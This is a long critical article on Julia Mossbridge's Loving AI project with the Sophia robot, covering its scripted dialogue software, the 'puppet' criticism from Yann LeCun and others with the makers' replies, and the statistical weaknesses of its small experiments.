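# Criticisms of Julia Mossbridge's Loving AI project and its use of the Sophia robot

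## What the Loving AI project did with the Sophia robot

Loving AI was a research project led by the American cognitive neuroscientist Julia Mossbridge in 2017 and 2018. Its members wrote software that let a robot or an on-screen character hold conversations meant to help people feel unconditional love. Most of the work used Sophia, a humanoid robot with a flexible rubber face that the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics first showed in 2016. Volunteers sat opposite the robot for 10 to 25 minutes, talked with it about awareness and emotion, and meditated to its spoken instructions. Before and after, they filled in questionnaires about their mood and how loving they felt.

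Doubts about the project arise because human writers supplied the robot's lines, the experiments were small, and both Mossbridge and one of the partner organisations also pursue parapsychology, the study of claimed abilities such as telepathy and precognition. Most of the published criticism, including that of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, was aimed at Sophia rather than Loving AI. The two are easily confused because Loving AI used the Sophia robot, but Sophia can run different control software. Stone (2018), in *Everything You Need To Know About Sophia’s Robot Love*, an article for Forbes, warned readers that the Sophia of the TED talks "is not at home here", because the code behind the robot's responses in Loving AI came from Mossbridge's team and from OpenCog, an open-source software project.

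### Members and aims

The project's first report, *Loving AI* (Goertzel, Mossbridge and colleagues, 2017), has five authors. Mossbridge was then at the Institute of Noetic Sciences (IONS), a Californian organisation that studies consciousness. Ben Goertzel, who co-led the project, was chief scientist of Hanson Robotics and a leading figure in OpenCog, which its developers intend as a step towards artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities instead of one narrow skill). Eddie Monroe led the technical work of adapting the robot's software. David Hanson headed the company that built the robot, and Gino Yu of Hong Kong Polytechnic University brought in students from his lab to help run the trials. The partner organisations were IONS, Hanson Robotics and the OpenCog Foundation. Carole Griggs, who is not listed as an author, had a large part in what the robot said. In *LovingAI*, Griggs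 recalls writing conversations for it based on iConscious, a model of human development that Griggs had co-created.

In *Building What We Struggle to Be*, Mossbridge (2017) recounts that the idea began when donors offered seed money for projects on unconditional love, which she describes as loving without strings attached. She reasoned that people are not very good at it, so perhaps a machine could give them the experience of being loved that way. The 2017 report describes the same aim in terms of the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which starts with food and safety and, in its later version, ends with self-transcendence, which means less concern with oneself and more care for others. Goertzel and colleagues argued that help at the top of the hierarchy could also help with the needs below it. They cited studies in which self-transcendence went along with better health, some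 of them among homeless or seriously ill people.

The project also had a larger aim of influencing the future of AI. In IONS's *Can Robots Teach You to Love?* (2018), Mossbridge says she is not an AI expert and joined because she sees the potential future of AI as "disastrous" and the project as a possible way to shift it. An earlier announcement, IONS's *Loving Artificial Intelligence* (2017), promised research towards AI with human welfare "coded into its very heart".

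Mossbridge gave her fullest argument in a 2017 Daily Beast interview, *Can Your Robot Love You?*, where she called love an "evolutionary hack". She argued that a fixed set of "if… then" rules for good behaviour could not cover every situation, because evolution could not prepare people for drones, phones or cars. In her view, love works like a sensor for unpredictable times and gives people the energy and trust to help one another when no rule fits. She thought an AI with something equivalent would solve problems more creatively, but she called this an empirical question and allowed that she could be wrong.

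The members wanted a machine that would both love people and make them feel loved. These are different goals, and questionnaires given to the human can provide evidence only about the second. The argument about rules running out also seems inconsistent with the dialogue software the team later built, which consisted mostly of "if… then" rules.

### A session from start to finish

The first sessions took place in Hong Kong in September 2017, with students from the Polytechnic and workers from a nearby science park. Each participant signed a consent form, put on a chest strap that recorded heartbeats, and completed four online questionnaires covering personal details, feelings of love and self-transcendence, mood, and resilience. The researchers did not tell participants that the conversation would be about love or self-transcendence.

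The participant then went into a private room where Sophia sat on a table and a videographer was filming. The two talked for 10 to 15 minutes. The robot's questions were about consciousness, emotion and what makes humans unique, and led into guided meditation, visualisation and relaxation exercises. Each exercise was a series of spoken instructions, and the software paused after each one for a set time, or until the participant spoke if that was sooner. Team members in the hall followed the transcript on a laptop and could prompt the robot to continue if it stalled.

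Two of the practices, deep listening and eye-gazing, normally need a second person. In deep listening, one partner attends fully to the other without judging or trying to fix anything. The robot's part was to keep its eyes on the participant's face, copy some of their expressions and give suitable replies. Mossbridge wrote afterwards that it had come close to being a "perfect mirror". She also wrote that it sometimes said things that made no sense and that the gears at the back of its head were visible. She thought these flaws helped because they made it clearer to participants that nobody was judging them.

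After the conversation the participant answered the self-report questionnaires again, took off the strap and talked the experience over with the researchers.

Monroe describes a malfunction on the last day. The night before, the team had added a feature that made the robot copy blinks. When a participant closed his eyes to meditate, the robot closed its eyes too, and then the instructions stopped. Monroe noticed from the transcript that nothing had happened for eight minutes. He refreshed the browser, which didn't help, then looked through the window in the door and saw the man and the robot sitting opposite each other with their eyes shut. After some hesitation he prompted the robot, and the session continued. The participant later spoke of a transcendent experience, which Monroe suspected might have been less profound without the malfunction. This is a single case, but the dialogue software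 was doing nothing during the silence that Monroe credits.

The second experiment took place in June 2018 at Sofia University in Palo Alto, California (the similar name is a coincidence). Sessions now lasted 25 minutes and included two meditations. Some participants interacted with the robot, some with an animated version of it on a laptop, and some with only its voice, played from a laptop with a black screen. *Emotionally-Sensitive AI-driven Android Interactions Improve Social Welfare*, a 2018 workshop paper by Mossbridge, Mayet and colleagues, describes both experiments.

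### How the software worked

In the first experiment, Google's speech-to-text service transcribed what the participant said. The text went to a dialogue engine based on ChatScript, a framework in which writers script conversations in advance as patterns and replies. When the text matched a pattern, the engine returned the corresponding reply. It also selected the robot's emotional expressions and determined which exercise came next. A text-to-voice program then spoke the reply, using recordings of a woman's voice.

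At the same time, the robot copied the participant's facial movements, regardless of what anyone said. The team called this mirroring. A camera in the robot's chest tracked the position of the participant's features, and the robot immediately reproduced the movements as well as it could. Hanson Robotics' *The Making of Sophia* explains that motor-driven cords anchored under the rubber skin move the robot's face. If the participant's eyebrows went up, the robot's did too, but no part of the system in this round estimated what the participant was feeling. An engineer had added the feature only the day before the sessions began, and Mossbridge recalled wondering whether participants would take it for "mere puppetry".

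The sources differ slightly on what software was running besides ChatScript. In September 2017, Goertzel and colleagues listed the OpenCog engine alongside ChatScript as part of the robot's underlying intelligence. In a 2018 blog post, Goertzel described the pilot's control system as "a relatively simple chat-bot type control script", which he thought was adequate for such a narrow task. Mossbridge and colleagues mention only ChatScript as the dialogue engine for that round. The later accounts are more specific, and according to them the Hong Kong participants were talking to a scripted chatbot.

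Two components of OpenCog steered the conversations in Palo Alto. Goertzel said OpenCog let the team combine perception, action and language more flexibly, but called this "frankly not a highly sophisticated use" of the system.

OpenPsi, the component that chose what to do next, is a model of motivation. It holds a set of goals, and each goal has an urge level, a number for how much that goal matters at the moment. Rules connect the goals to behaviour, and every rule has the same form:

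Context + Action → Goal Satisfaction

The context is what the participant has just said or shown, and the action is something the robot can say or do with its face. A small invented example shows how a choice comes about. Suppose there are two goals, "begin the meditation" with an urge of 0.8 and "put the participant at ease" with an urge of 0.5, and one rule for each:

- The participant agrees to try + speak the opening instruction → "begin the meditation"
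- The participant hesitates + smile and speak a reassuring line → "put the participant at ease"

Suppose the participant says, "I don't think I'd be any good at this." Starting the meditation is the more urgent goal, but its rule requires the participant's agreement, which the robot doesn't have yet. The reassurance rule applies, so the robot smiles and says the reassuring line. If the participant then says, "All right, I'll try," the meditation rule applies and the exercise begins. The real system worked similarly. OpenPsi adjusted the weight of parts of the dialogue according to what participants said about their willingness to do the practices. Mossbridge and colleagues themselves call this "relatively simple rule-based AI".

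OpenPsi grew out of a psychological theory by Dietrich Dörner, which the AI researcher Joscha Bach had turned into a computer model. In that theory, an emotion consists largely of settings that change how a system perceives, thinks and acts, together with a measure of pleasure or distress. When Goertzel and colleagues wrote of emotions influencing the robot's choices, they meant settings of this kind.

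The other component, Ghost, held a stock of prepared words, phrases, sounds and facial movements for the robot to use. Much of this material was probably not new. The project's public code, OpenCog's *loving-ai-ghost* (2018), consists of the earlier ChatScript dialogues converted into Ghost's format, and its creation date is May 2018, a month before the second experiment. Unlike present-day chatbots, the robot did not use a large language model to compose its replies.

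To read participants' faces in the second experiment, the team used a convolutional neural network, a machine-learning model that learns visual patterns from labelled pictures. The network took a small image of the participant's face and the positions of 68 points on it, and gave a probability for each of seven states: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust, surprise and neutral. Its training data included 28,709 pictures that other researchers had gathered through Google's image search and sorted by hand.

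Ghost took the strongest emotion the network detected and played a prepared expression to match, at about the intensity of the participant's own. The robot's expression built up gradually and peaked about two seconds after the participant's. Blinks and closed eyes no longer had any effect. Because the robot now responded to the network's label for a face instead of copying the face's shape, a wrong label could produce a mismatched expression. The network correctly labeled 63 percent of the pictures held back for testing, which is far better than guessing among seven labels but leaves room for many mismatches in a 25-minute session.

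The team had the robot mirror people's expressions because people tend to feel understood when they see their expressions returned. Mossbridge and colleagues connect this with mirror neurons, brain cells that some researchers link to empathy, though they call their own approach an "untested attempt" to stimulate these neurons. According to Hanson Robotics, however, participants found conversations more pleasant when the robot failed to copy their fearful expressions.

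When the reporter Zara Stone visited in the summer of 2018, the robot's eyes followed her and its lips moved in response to a smile. It also called her "Error" because the software could not handle the name Zara.

### What became of the project

The partnership changed over time. Hanson Robotics' 2018 post *Finding Your Zen with Sophia* describes Loving AI as a collaboration between the company's AI group, Goertzel's blockchain venture SingularityNET, and Lia, Inc., a California firm that Mossbridge and Monroe by then listed as their affiliation. The post also mentions a session in which Sophia led the wellness author Deepak Chopra through a meditation.

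The team had entered the IBM Watson AI XPrize, a four-year, $5 million competition for using AI to address large social problems. XPRIZE advanced 59 of 147 teams to the second round and allowed for later entrants (XPRIZE, 2017), and Stone found Loving AI still competing in August 2018. That November, XPRIZE cut the field from 62 teams to 30 and chose ten for special recognition (XPRIZE, 2018), but Loving AI was not among the ten. It is also not listed in The Robot Report's *IBM Watson AI XPRIZE announces 10 semifinalist teams* (2020), so it did not reach the semifinals.

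*Mind-Modeling and Loving AI Development* describes a more ambitious version planned for 2019. The team wanted to give Sophia "a genuine 'model of mind' for the first time", meaning a working picture of the other person's thoughts, feelings and intentions that it could keep between sessions. The team believed the robot needed this to express unconditional love genuinely, so by the team's own standard, the robot that people met in 2017 and 2018 could not yet do so. The public code last changed in February 2019.

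Mossbridge also applied the theme to other software. The slides for Mossbridge's 2023 talk *Spirituality & Tech* cover Loving AI and then The Institute for Love and Time, which offers self-guided programs for trauma and resilience. In them, Mossbridge still recommends AI as a "healer of our relationships". In a later post, Griggs calls the project groundbreaking and invites AI developers to work with specialists in human development on similar systems.

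## The charge that Sophia was a scripted puppet, and its makers' answers

The best-known attack on Sophia came from Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook. On 4 January 2018 he shared a Business Insider interview with the robot from the month before and wrote, "This is to AI as prestidigitation is to real magic" (prestidigitation is sleight of hand). Ghosh, in *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'*, reports that he proposed calling it "Cargo Cult AI", "Potemkin AI" or "Wizard-of-Oz AI". A cargo cult copies the outward form of something without the parts that make it work. Potemkin villages, in the Russian legend, were painted fronts with nothing behind them, and the Wizard of Oz was a man working controls behind a curtain. LeCun also accused Business Insider of being "complicit in this scam".

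Three days later somebody replied from Sophia's Twitter account. GearBrain's *Sophia the robot is a scam and a 'bulls**t puppet'* quotes the message, which described the robot as "a bit hurt" by the remarks and added, "I do not pretend to be who I am not." A fan told Sophia not to take it personally, and LeCun quoted the fan in a Facebook post on 17 January as an example of someone the makers had fooled. According to the Daily Dot, he blamed "the (human) puppeteers behind Sophia" and said of the robot, "It has no feeling, no opinions, and zero understanding of what it says."

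LeCun's quoted remarks do not mention Loving AI, which had run its first sessions four months earlier. He criticized the celebrity robot, the people who spoke in its name and the journalists who played along.

### The case against the public Sophia

The October before LeCun's complaint, Sharma and Cianciolo (2017) objected in *We're All Getting Played by Sophia the Robot* that AI is a technology and not "an individual, object, or sentient being". Reporters' findings mostly support the critics. The news site Quartz reported that people had supplied Sophia's lines when it spoke at the United Nations or to the television host Jimmy Fallon, although software might choose when to say them. Experts who had read the robot's open-source code agreed that it was probably best described as a chatbot with a face. Greshko (2018), in *Meet Sophia, the Robot That Looks Almost Human*, compared its speeches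 to those of the mechanical Abraham Lincoln at Disney World.

The "Wizard-of-Oz" label is harder to defend if taken literally. Robotics researchers use the term for a set-up in which a hidden person controls a machine that seems to act alone. In an interview published by the World Economic Forum (2017), Sophia gave answers "ranging in quality from impressive to nonsensical" to unplanned questions. A hidden person could have avoided the nonsense, which one would expect from a program that matches keywords to stored replies and sometimes picks the wrong one.

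Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist, objected to presenting Sophia as a human speaker, however clever its software. In November 2018 the World AI Show in Mauritius invited her to take part, and then its organisers advertised the robot as if it were a person giving a talk. Bryson's *Putting Sophia or Diella on stage, ethically* (2018) reproduces the two letters she sent them. In the first, she declined to take part, writing that if they were claiming that a robot was giving a keynote, "I cannot support this kind of fraud." The organisers replied with a long email about how much the meeting mattered for Africa. She answered that it would not help African farmers if she joined "a charade that deceives them about who actually controls technology". She would come only if the organisers made it clear that the robot was reading a speech someone else had prepared, named that person or agency, and put one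 of the robot's programmers on the panel to answer questions.

Travel problems kept Bryson from attending, but she heard afterwards that the organisers had told the audience the speech was completely scripted. She later appeared with Sophia at a banking event whose organisers were equally open about the scripting. So Bryson accepted the robot and its script, as long as the audience knew who had written the words.

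She also thought the critics relied too much on the word "puppet", which becomes "a worse and worse metaphor" as AI improves. A system that composes its own sentences isn't much like a puppet, but a person or company still built it and should answer for what it does. In letters from 2025, Bryson applied this to Diella, an AI system with the title of minister in Albania's government, which was due to appear on a panel at an anti-corruption conference in Vienna. She told the organisers that nobody had "confessed who is programming the Albanian AI", and that on stage she would ask who was responsible for its actions and what record there was of its decisions. The organisers then took Diella off the panel.

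Bryson also referred her readers to *Mama Mia It's Sophia: A Show Robot Or Dangerous Platform To Mislead?* (2018), a long article on the history of show robots that the British roboticist Noel Sharkey had just published in Forbes. In *The political choreography of the Sophia robot* (2021), the philosophers Jaana Parviainen and Mark Coeckelbergh interpreted the robot's world tour as a set of staged performances that helped to build a market for social robots. They considered this more important than the debate over whether a robot could be a citizen. Sophia's fees fit this interpretation. Riccio, a theatre professor who wrote for Hanson's robots from 2005 and was the company's creative director from 2018 to early 2019, reported in *Sophia Robot* (2021) that the robot earned $30,000 to $50,000 per appearance.

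### The makers' defence

Goertzel, as Hanson Robotics' chief scientist, did most of the answering. He told Business Insider that he had never pretended Sophia was close to human-level intelligence. The robot, he said, was a piece of human-looking hardware that ran different programs on different occasions. In his 2018 blog post Goertzel lists three:

- A "timeline editor" plays a fixed script. The company used it for speeches, and occasionally for interviews when the journalist had supplied the questions beforehand.
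- A chatbot picks from a large stock of reply templates, going by the context and "a limited level of understanding". Sometimes it takes a reply from the internet or generates one partly at random.
- OpenCog was still mostly a research system.

By Goertzel's own account, most of the public appearances that made Sophia famous used the timeline editor or the chatbot. They didn't involve OpenCog, which has the best claim of any part of the system to be serious AI research. His early examples of OpenCog at work are modest. At a research conference in 2016, Sophia produced odd dialogue from statistical models trained on Philip K. Dick's novels, and a companion robot called Han made some logical deductions that Goertzel calls trivial. OpenCog did not become stable enough to control the human-sized robots in real time until 2018.

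Goertzel's main argument was that LeCun applied a double standard. He said that Facebook and Google didn't have human-level intelligence either, and that it was "a bit outrageous" to treat Facebook's narrow AI as real and Sophia's as fake. He has a point about the technology. Sophia did combine face tracking, emotion recognition, speech and movement, and Andrew Spielberg, then a PhD student at MIT, told Quartz that getting so many human-like components to work together was probably its biggest contribution. But LeCun was accusing the makers of deceiving people, which they could have done even if Sophia's software had been as good as Facebook's. Goertzel also made two claims that are irrelevant to whether audiences understood what they were watching. He said that Facebook had manipulated voters with Russian fake news, which Ghosh called "something of an exaggeration", and he attributed the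 hostility to jealousy.

His record on that question is mixed. He explained the control systems in a magazine article in the autumn of 2017, before LeCun's tweet, and again to reporters who asked. In his blog post he asks whether posting clear information online is enough, or whether Sophia's creators had a duty to correct misconceptions more actively, but he doesn't answer. He calls such questions "somewhat peripheral" and says he is more interested in the research.

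He had been franker in November 2017, in The Verge's *Sophia the robot’s co-creator says the bot may not be true AI* (2017). He said it was "not ideal" that some people thought Sophia had general intelligence, but he also saw benefits in the mistake. For most of his career, people had believed that human-level AI was hopeless. He expected it within five to ten years, so he considered the belief that it had already arrived "a smaller error than thinking we'll never get there". He said that talk about probabilistic logic meant nothing to an audience, whereas a smiling robot face made them feel that such AI might be near. Asked what a start-up gains from massive international publicity, he said, "This is obvious." That answer hurts his case, because if the false impression helped the company and its chief scientist knew that it did, it's difficult to blame it entirely on careless journalists.

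David Hanson did more to create the impression. When Fallon asked on the Tonight Show whether Sophia was "basically alive", Hanson replied, "Oh yeah, she is basically alive." He was repeating Fallon's phrase on a comedy programme, which partly excuses the answer, but The Verge still called it "grossly misleading". When the reporter asked Goertzel about it, he said that Hanson was an artist who spoke from the heart and wanted to make his sculptures come alive. Hanson Robotics took a similar line on its website, where the robot's first-person introduction describes it as partly a "science fiction character" and partly "real science" without saying which part is which.

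Citing Jeanne Lim, the company's marketing chief and later its chief executive, Riccio reports that writers scripted 90 percent of Sophia's events at first, and that the robot later switched between scripts and chatbot replies. Before Sophia spoke at the Rhode Island School of Design's commencement, Riccio rehearsed the robot's supposedly spontaneous exchange with the school's president. Audrey Brown, the main early writer, supplied the lines about destroying humans, which Riccio says drew media attention as intended. While the software searched for a reply, the robot made programmed head and arm movements to keep up the "illusion of thinking and feeling". The writers also gave Sophia a backstory in which it was very young and still learning, so that people would sympathize when it made mistakes.

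Riccio asks himself, "Am I complicit in the ruse?" He answers that Sophia is a performance. Audiences suspend disbelief for actors without knowing what the actors really feel, and he thinks judging the robot by the standards of the latest AI misses the point. This is the best defence of Sophia that anyone involved has offered, and it seems about right for a talk show or a pop festival. But it works only where people know they are watching a performance. In March 2018, at a session on disruptive technology, Sophia told senior NATO officers that AI could help the alliance analyse data and make decisions. The officers had come to learn about AI but heard a script by a freelance writer. Bryson's conditions would have fixed most of this with little effort.

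### How much of the charge applies to Loving AI

Calling a robot a puppet can mean that people wrote its words, that someone was controlling it live, or that its makers misled the audience into believing it had a mind. Loving AI is more open to some of these accusations than to others.

Griggs and others wrote the lines, and the software only chose among them. Goertzel and colleagues also thank Audrey Brown, though they don't specify what she contributed. LeCun's phrase about "zero understanding" is as true of this robot as of the one on television. The lack of understanding may matter less here, because a listener can relax to a voice that understands nothing. Meditation teachers have long recorded their instructions, and nobody calls the recordings fraudulent.

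However, the team described the robot as more than a recording. Goertzel and colleagues wrote that they had used AI to make Sophia "especially insightful about consciousness, human uniqueness, and emotions", and Mossbridge wrote that the robot "thoughtfully considered" what people told it. A program that matches text to patterns has no insight and doesn't consider anything. The same 2017 report names the scripting software and mentions that it is for closely scripted replies, so a careful reader could have worked out how the robot produced its answers. Still, the research team itself was using the sort of description that LeCun complained about.

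A conversation can also feel more intelligent than the software behind it because the human does much to keep it going. A Quartz reporter saw this at a public event in Hong Kong in December 2017, where Sophia chatted with visitors and then led a woman through a meditation in front of a crowd. The robot often gave an irrelevant answer and then asked a question of its own, and the visitors ignored the answer and replied to the question. Nick Enfield, a linguist who saw parts of the conversation, explained that people feel obliged to answer questions and forgive a robot for awkward remarks they wouldn't accept from a person they knew. The Loving AI dialogues also relied heavily on questions, and on subjects, such as awareness, where almost any reply can seem deep.

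Sophia mostly ran without anyone controlling it live. The team's prompt after the eight-minute silence restarted a script and added no new dialogue. An operator from Hanson Robotics also helped run the trials, but the company typically sends an operator and a manager with the robot. Goertzel and colleagues don't record whether participants knew that people outside could step in. Participants should have been told, but not telling them would be a small omission compared with running a true Wizard of Oz experiment, in which a hidden person chooses the replies.

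It is less clear whether the project misled anyone. Its members had asked people to come and talk with a robot, and the participants could see the machinery in its head, so nobody in those sessions could have mistaken it for a person. Mossbridge told Baer (2017) that Hanson likes to keep hats and headscarves off his robots so that the gears constantly remind people what they are dealing with. Leaving the head uncovered also has a practical purpose because, according to Riccio, the holes in the skull let out heat, and Sophia risks shutting down if it wears a wig for long.

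But LeCun never suggested that people took Sophia for a human being. The fan who consoled it on Twitter presumably knew it was a robot and thought it had feelings anyway. The question is whether the participants knew how little the robot understood, and the evidence is mixed. One of them was an engineer who, in Mossbridge's words, "knew all the tricks" and was still impressed. But when answering a worry that participants might infantilise the robot, Mossbridge told Baer as a good sign that they thought it "seemed intelligent, kind, and wise". One visitor to the Hong Kong event had flown in from Thailand to interview Sophia and had drawn up its astrological chart. She said the idea of conscious robots was causing quite a stir in her spiritual community. Seeing the robot's gears does little to show an audience like that how limited its understanding is.

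Mossbridge had worried about "mere puppetry" herself, and she had also thought about how one-sided the relationship was. When Baer raised the concern that Sophia couldn't return anyone's affection, Mossbridge compared the robot to her pet lizard. Emotionally, she feels that the lizard loves her. Rationally, she assumes that to the lizard she is "a blur that gives her crickets", but holding the animal feels good anyway. The comparison is partly apt, because people can enjoy feeling loved without believing that they are. Goertzel made much the same point to Business Insider when he said that people want to relate to Sophia as a character even if you tell them it doesn't understand.

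The comparison fails because nobody designed the lizard to seem loving. The Loving AI team made the robot copy people's blinks because, as Mossbridge explained, people who synchronise their blinks feel closer and like each other more. Goertzel thought the robot could give people "the experience of being seen" even when it didn't fully understand them. The technique could therefore be used to manipulate people, since it produces closeness whether or not the robot understands them. Mossbridge openly told Baer that the team was working to "exploit the human willingness" to treat robots as providers of helpful experiences, in this case the experience of unconditional love.

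The team's good purpose matters, and so does the volunteers' agreement to take part in a study. But the protection lay in the team's intentions, which is less reassuring because the mirroring would work just as well for someone with something to sell. Sophia was already used in marketing. Hanson Robotics advertises it for campaigns, and Riccio gives its fee for a commercial as $200,000 to $350,000.

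## Whether the experiments support the project's claims

The worry about manipulation rests on the assumption that the robot made people feel closer and more loving. All the direct evidence for that comes from the team's own experiments, which involved at most about 70 people.

### The two experiments and their results

Ten people took part in the pilot in September 2017. On average, their loving feelings increased, especially towards robots, their mood became more pleasant and their heart rates fell. Their arousal (how keyed-up they felt) did not change. Goertzel and colleagues begin their report by calling the pilot "an exciting success" that demonstrated the robot's ability to "increase human well-being and advance human consciousness". A few pages later they write that it was very small, had no matched controls (similar people who answer the same questions without the treatment), and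 was therefore "preliminary and inconclusive". The later description is right, because a pilot of this size can show that volunteers will complete the session and questionnaires, but not that the robot advances anyone's consciousness.

In the 2018 workshop paper, Mossbridge and colleagues report on 26 people in experiment 1 (Hong Kong) and 35 in experiment 2 (Palo Alto). The table below shows how each measure changed from before the session to after it, or during the session for the emotions that the neural network detected. A p-value is the probability of getting a change at least that large if only chance were at work. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

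| Measure | Experiment 1 (26 people) | Experiment 2 (35 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Loving feelings | rose (p < 0.002) | rose (p < 0.05) |
| Unconditional love | rose (p < 0.02) | rose (p < 0.008) |
| Pleasant mood | rose (p < 0.005) | no significant change (p > 0.65) |
| Arousal | no significant change (p > 0.40) | no significant change (p > 0.35) |
| Heart rate variability | rose (p < 0.02) | no data |
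| Detected anger | no data | fell (p < 0.000002) |
| Detected disgust | no data | fell (p < 0.03) |
| Detected surprise | no data | fell, borderline (p < 0.075) |
| Detected fear | no data | no significant change |
| Detected sadness | no data | rose (p < 0.005) |

The team interpreted the rise in heart rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, as a sign of lower mental effort. The change in mood in experiment 2 was still not significant with one unusual participant left out (p > 0.20).

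The love scores are the project's best results, since they rose in both experiments. But they measure how much love participants felt. The point of the project was to make people feel loved, and the paper has no score for that. Mossbridge told Baer that love "arises when we feel loved. It's reciprocal." She may be right, but the published results don't test that claim.

The 26 people in experiment 1 probably include the ten from the pilot, though this is unclear. The workshop paper describes only one Hong Kong experiment. Its file also contains text fragments behind a chart, apparently from an earlier draft, that place this experiment at Hong Kong Polytechnic University in or around September 2017. However, according to the fragments, participants received 40 Hong Kong dollars (about $5), whereas Mossbridge wrote that the pilot volunteers came "for no pay". If the ten are among the 26, experiment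 1 is the pilot plus 16 more people, so its results don't independently confirm the pilot's. The fragments also put 36 people in experiment 2 instead of 35, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

### What else could have raised the scores

Everyone in these experiments had a session with a machine. There was no comparison group that meditated with a human teacher or sat quietly for 15 minutes wearing the heart strap. The higher scores may therefore have come from the robot, the meditation, the rest, the novelty of meeting a famous robot, or a wish to please the researchers.

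A small experiment by another team shows why a comparison group matters. In *Robot-Assisted Mindfulness Practice*, Alimardani, Kemmeren and colleagues (2020) divided 28 people new to meditation into two groups of 14. For six minutes, one group followed a breathing meditation led by Pepper, a humanoid robot, while the other listened to Pepper lecture about mindfulness. Average mood scores rose by about 8 points in the meditation group and 7 in the lecture group, and the groups did not differ significantly. Without the lecture group, the researchers could easily have credited the meditation with the whole improvement. However, groups of 14 are too small to rule out a modest benefit from meditating. The experiment also can't show whether the robot helped, because both groups had it.

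Klęczek, Rice and Alimardani did test the robot's contribution in *Robots as Mental Health Coaches* (2024). They stressed students with timed mental arithmetic, then randomly assigned them to a four-minute breathing exercise with either a Pepper robot or written instructions on a laptop. Among the 36 students with usable data, the two groups reported similar levels of stress, but their brain and skin signals differed. The laptop group tended to calm down, sometimes with signs of boredom, while some people in the robot group became calmer and others excited. A robot may therefore change how people respond to the exercise without making them report less stress than they would with written instructions.

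In *Exploring LLM-powered multi-session human-robot interactions with university students* (2025), participants talked with a robot run by a large language model, and their mood did not change significantly in any of four sessions. This counts slightly in Loving AI's favour because it suggests that merely meeting a robot isn't enough to improve mood, though one null result is weak evidence.

The heart data have the same problem as the questionnaires. Mossbridge reported that every pilot participant's heart rate dropped. But the participants had come in from outside, filled in forms, and spent a quarter of an hour sitting and doing relaxation exercises. Most people's hearts would slow under those conditions, whoever gave the instructions, and slow breathing can raise heart rate variability by itself.

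It's also hard to rule out a demand effect, in which people sense what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. As a precaution, the team didn't tell participants the topic and left the exact purpose of the study out of the recruitment fliers. Mossbridge also wrote that the robot never mentioned love in the pilot. But participants answered the same questions about love, including love for robots, before and after meeting a robot, so many of them could have guessed the study's purpose.

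Goertzel and colleagues answered this worry by pointing to the arousal scores. They wrote that if everything had changed in a positive direction, they would have worried that participants "were trying to tell us what we wanted to hear". This only helps if participants could tell whether feeling calmer or more energetic after a robot's meditation class counted as positive. By 2018 the team had settled on calmer and listed a drop in arousal among its hypotheses, but no significant drop appeared. That is some evidence against people-pleasing, but it also means that one of the team's predictions failed.

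Mossbridge was more impressed by a sceptic. On the first day of the pilot, a man wrote "AI IS FAKE" on his questionnaire before the session. Afterwards he said he had felt disconnected from the robot, but his heart rate had fallen and his love score had risen. "He didn't want to be affected, but he was," she wrote. His case shows that a person didn't need to be enthusiastic about AI to improve. But a sceptic can still relax while sitting in a chair, or give more positive answers to be polite to the researchers. His case also fits badly with Mossbridge's own explanation, that feeling connected to the robot allowed people to do the work of meditation, because he improved without feeling that connection.

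A similar difficulty arises with the participant who described a transcendent experience after the robot's eight-minute silence. His eyes were shut, so he couldn't have seen the robot close its own eyes in response. He was more or less meditating alone, except for a cameraman circling the room. The eye contact beforehand may have put him in the right frame of mind, or he may just have needed some peace and quiet. A comparison group that sat in silence would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

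He was also one of the last three pilot participants, the only ones whose blinks the robot copied. Mossbridge thought these three felt the strongest connection and credited the blink copying. But three people are too few to show that, and changing the robot partway through a study of ten people makes the average harder to interpret.

### The voice-only comparison

Experiment 2 compared versions of the machine. Unconditional love rose significantly among people who talked with the robot (p < 0.05) and almost significantly among those who saw its animated face on a laptop (p < 0.07). It barely rose among those who heard only the voice. General loving feelings rose, but not significantly, in the robot and animated-face groups and stayed flat in the voice-only group. Mossbridge and colleagues concluded that the effects came from the technology itself, "rather than response bias or experimenter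 style".

The team's best argument is that people in all three groups filled in the same questionnaires, so if they were only being polite, scores should have risen in all of them. But someone who volunteers to talk with an android and gets a black screen may be disappointed, or may guess that this isn't the version the researchers are excited about. The paper also doesn't mention random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start.

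There is a more basic statistical problem. If one group improves significantly and another doesn't, it doesn't follow that the two groups differ significantly from each other. Here is an invented example. Suppose 12 people talk with a robot and 12 others with a voice. The robot group's love scores rise by 0.64 standard deviations on average and the voice group's by 0.20 (a standard deviation measures how much the individual changes vary, and is the same in both groups here). The standard error, which is the uncertainty in each group's average, is 1/√12, or about 0.29. For the difference between the groups it is √(1/12 + 1/12), or about 0.41, because both averages are uncertain. Dividing each change by its standard error gives:

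- Robot group: 0.64 / 0.29 ≈ 2.2, so p ≈ 0.05
- Voice group: 0.20 / 0.29 ≈ 0.7, so p ≈ 0.5
- Difference between them: 0.44 / 0.41 ≈ 1.1, so p ≈ 0.3

The difference between the groups is weak evidence that the robot works better than the voice, although a reader judging by each group's separate results might conclude that only the robot works. If the two were equally effective, a gap this large would still appear by chance about three times in ten. The researchers would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.44.

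The groups in experiment 2 were much smaller. The paper doesn't give their sizes, but it does report how well changes in two detected emotions, happiness and sadness, predicted each group's change in love. For a regression with two predictors,

p = (1 − r²)^((n − 3)/2)

where r² is the share of the variation that the predictors account for and n is the number of people. The published figures fit about 14 people with the robot, 11 with the animated face and 10 with the voice. Mossbridge and colleagues report no direct test of whether love rose by different amounts in these groups, so the voice-only result can't carry the weight they put on it. In their conclusions they also write that the rise in loving feelings was significant only where participants could see the robot or the avatar. By their own figures, general loving feelings did not rise significantly in either of those groups.

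### Emotions read from faces

The neural network also found changes in people's faces, which are harder to fake than questionnaire answers. But it mislabelled more than a third of its test pictures, and the paper gives no separate check of its accuracy on the participants. It also detected a significant rise in sadness, although the session was meant to make people feel more loving. Mossbridge has said that the network confused sadness with neutral expressions, so people's faces may simply have relaxed while they meditated. The fall in detected anger could have a similar explanation if the network sometimes mistook a frown of concentration for anger. Its readings are good evidence that faces changed, but weaker evidence of what people were feeling.

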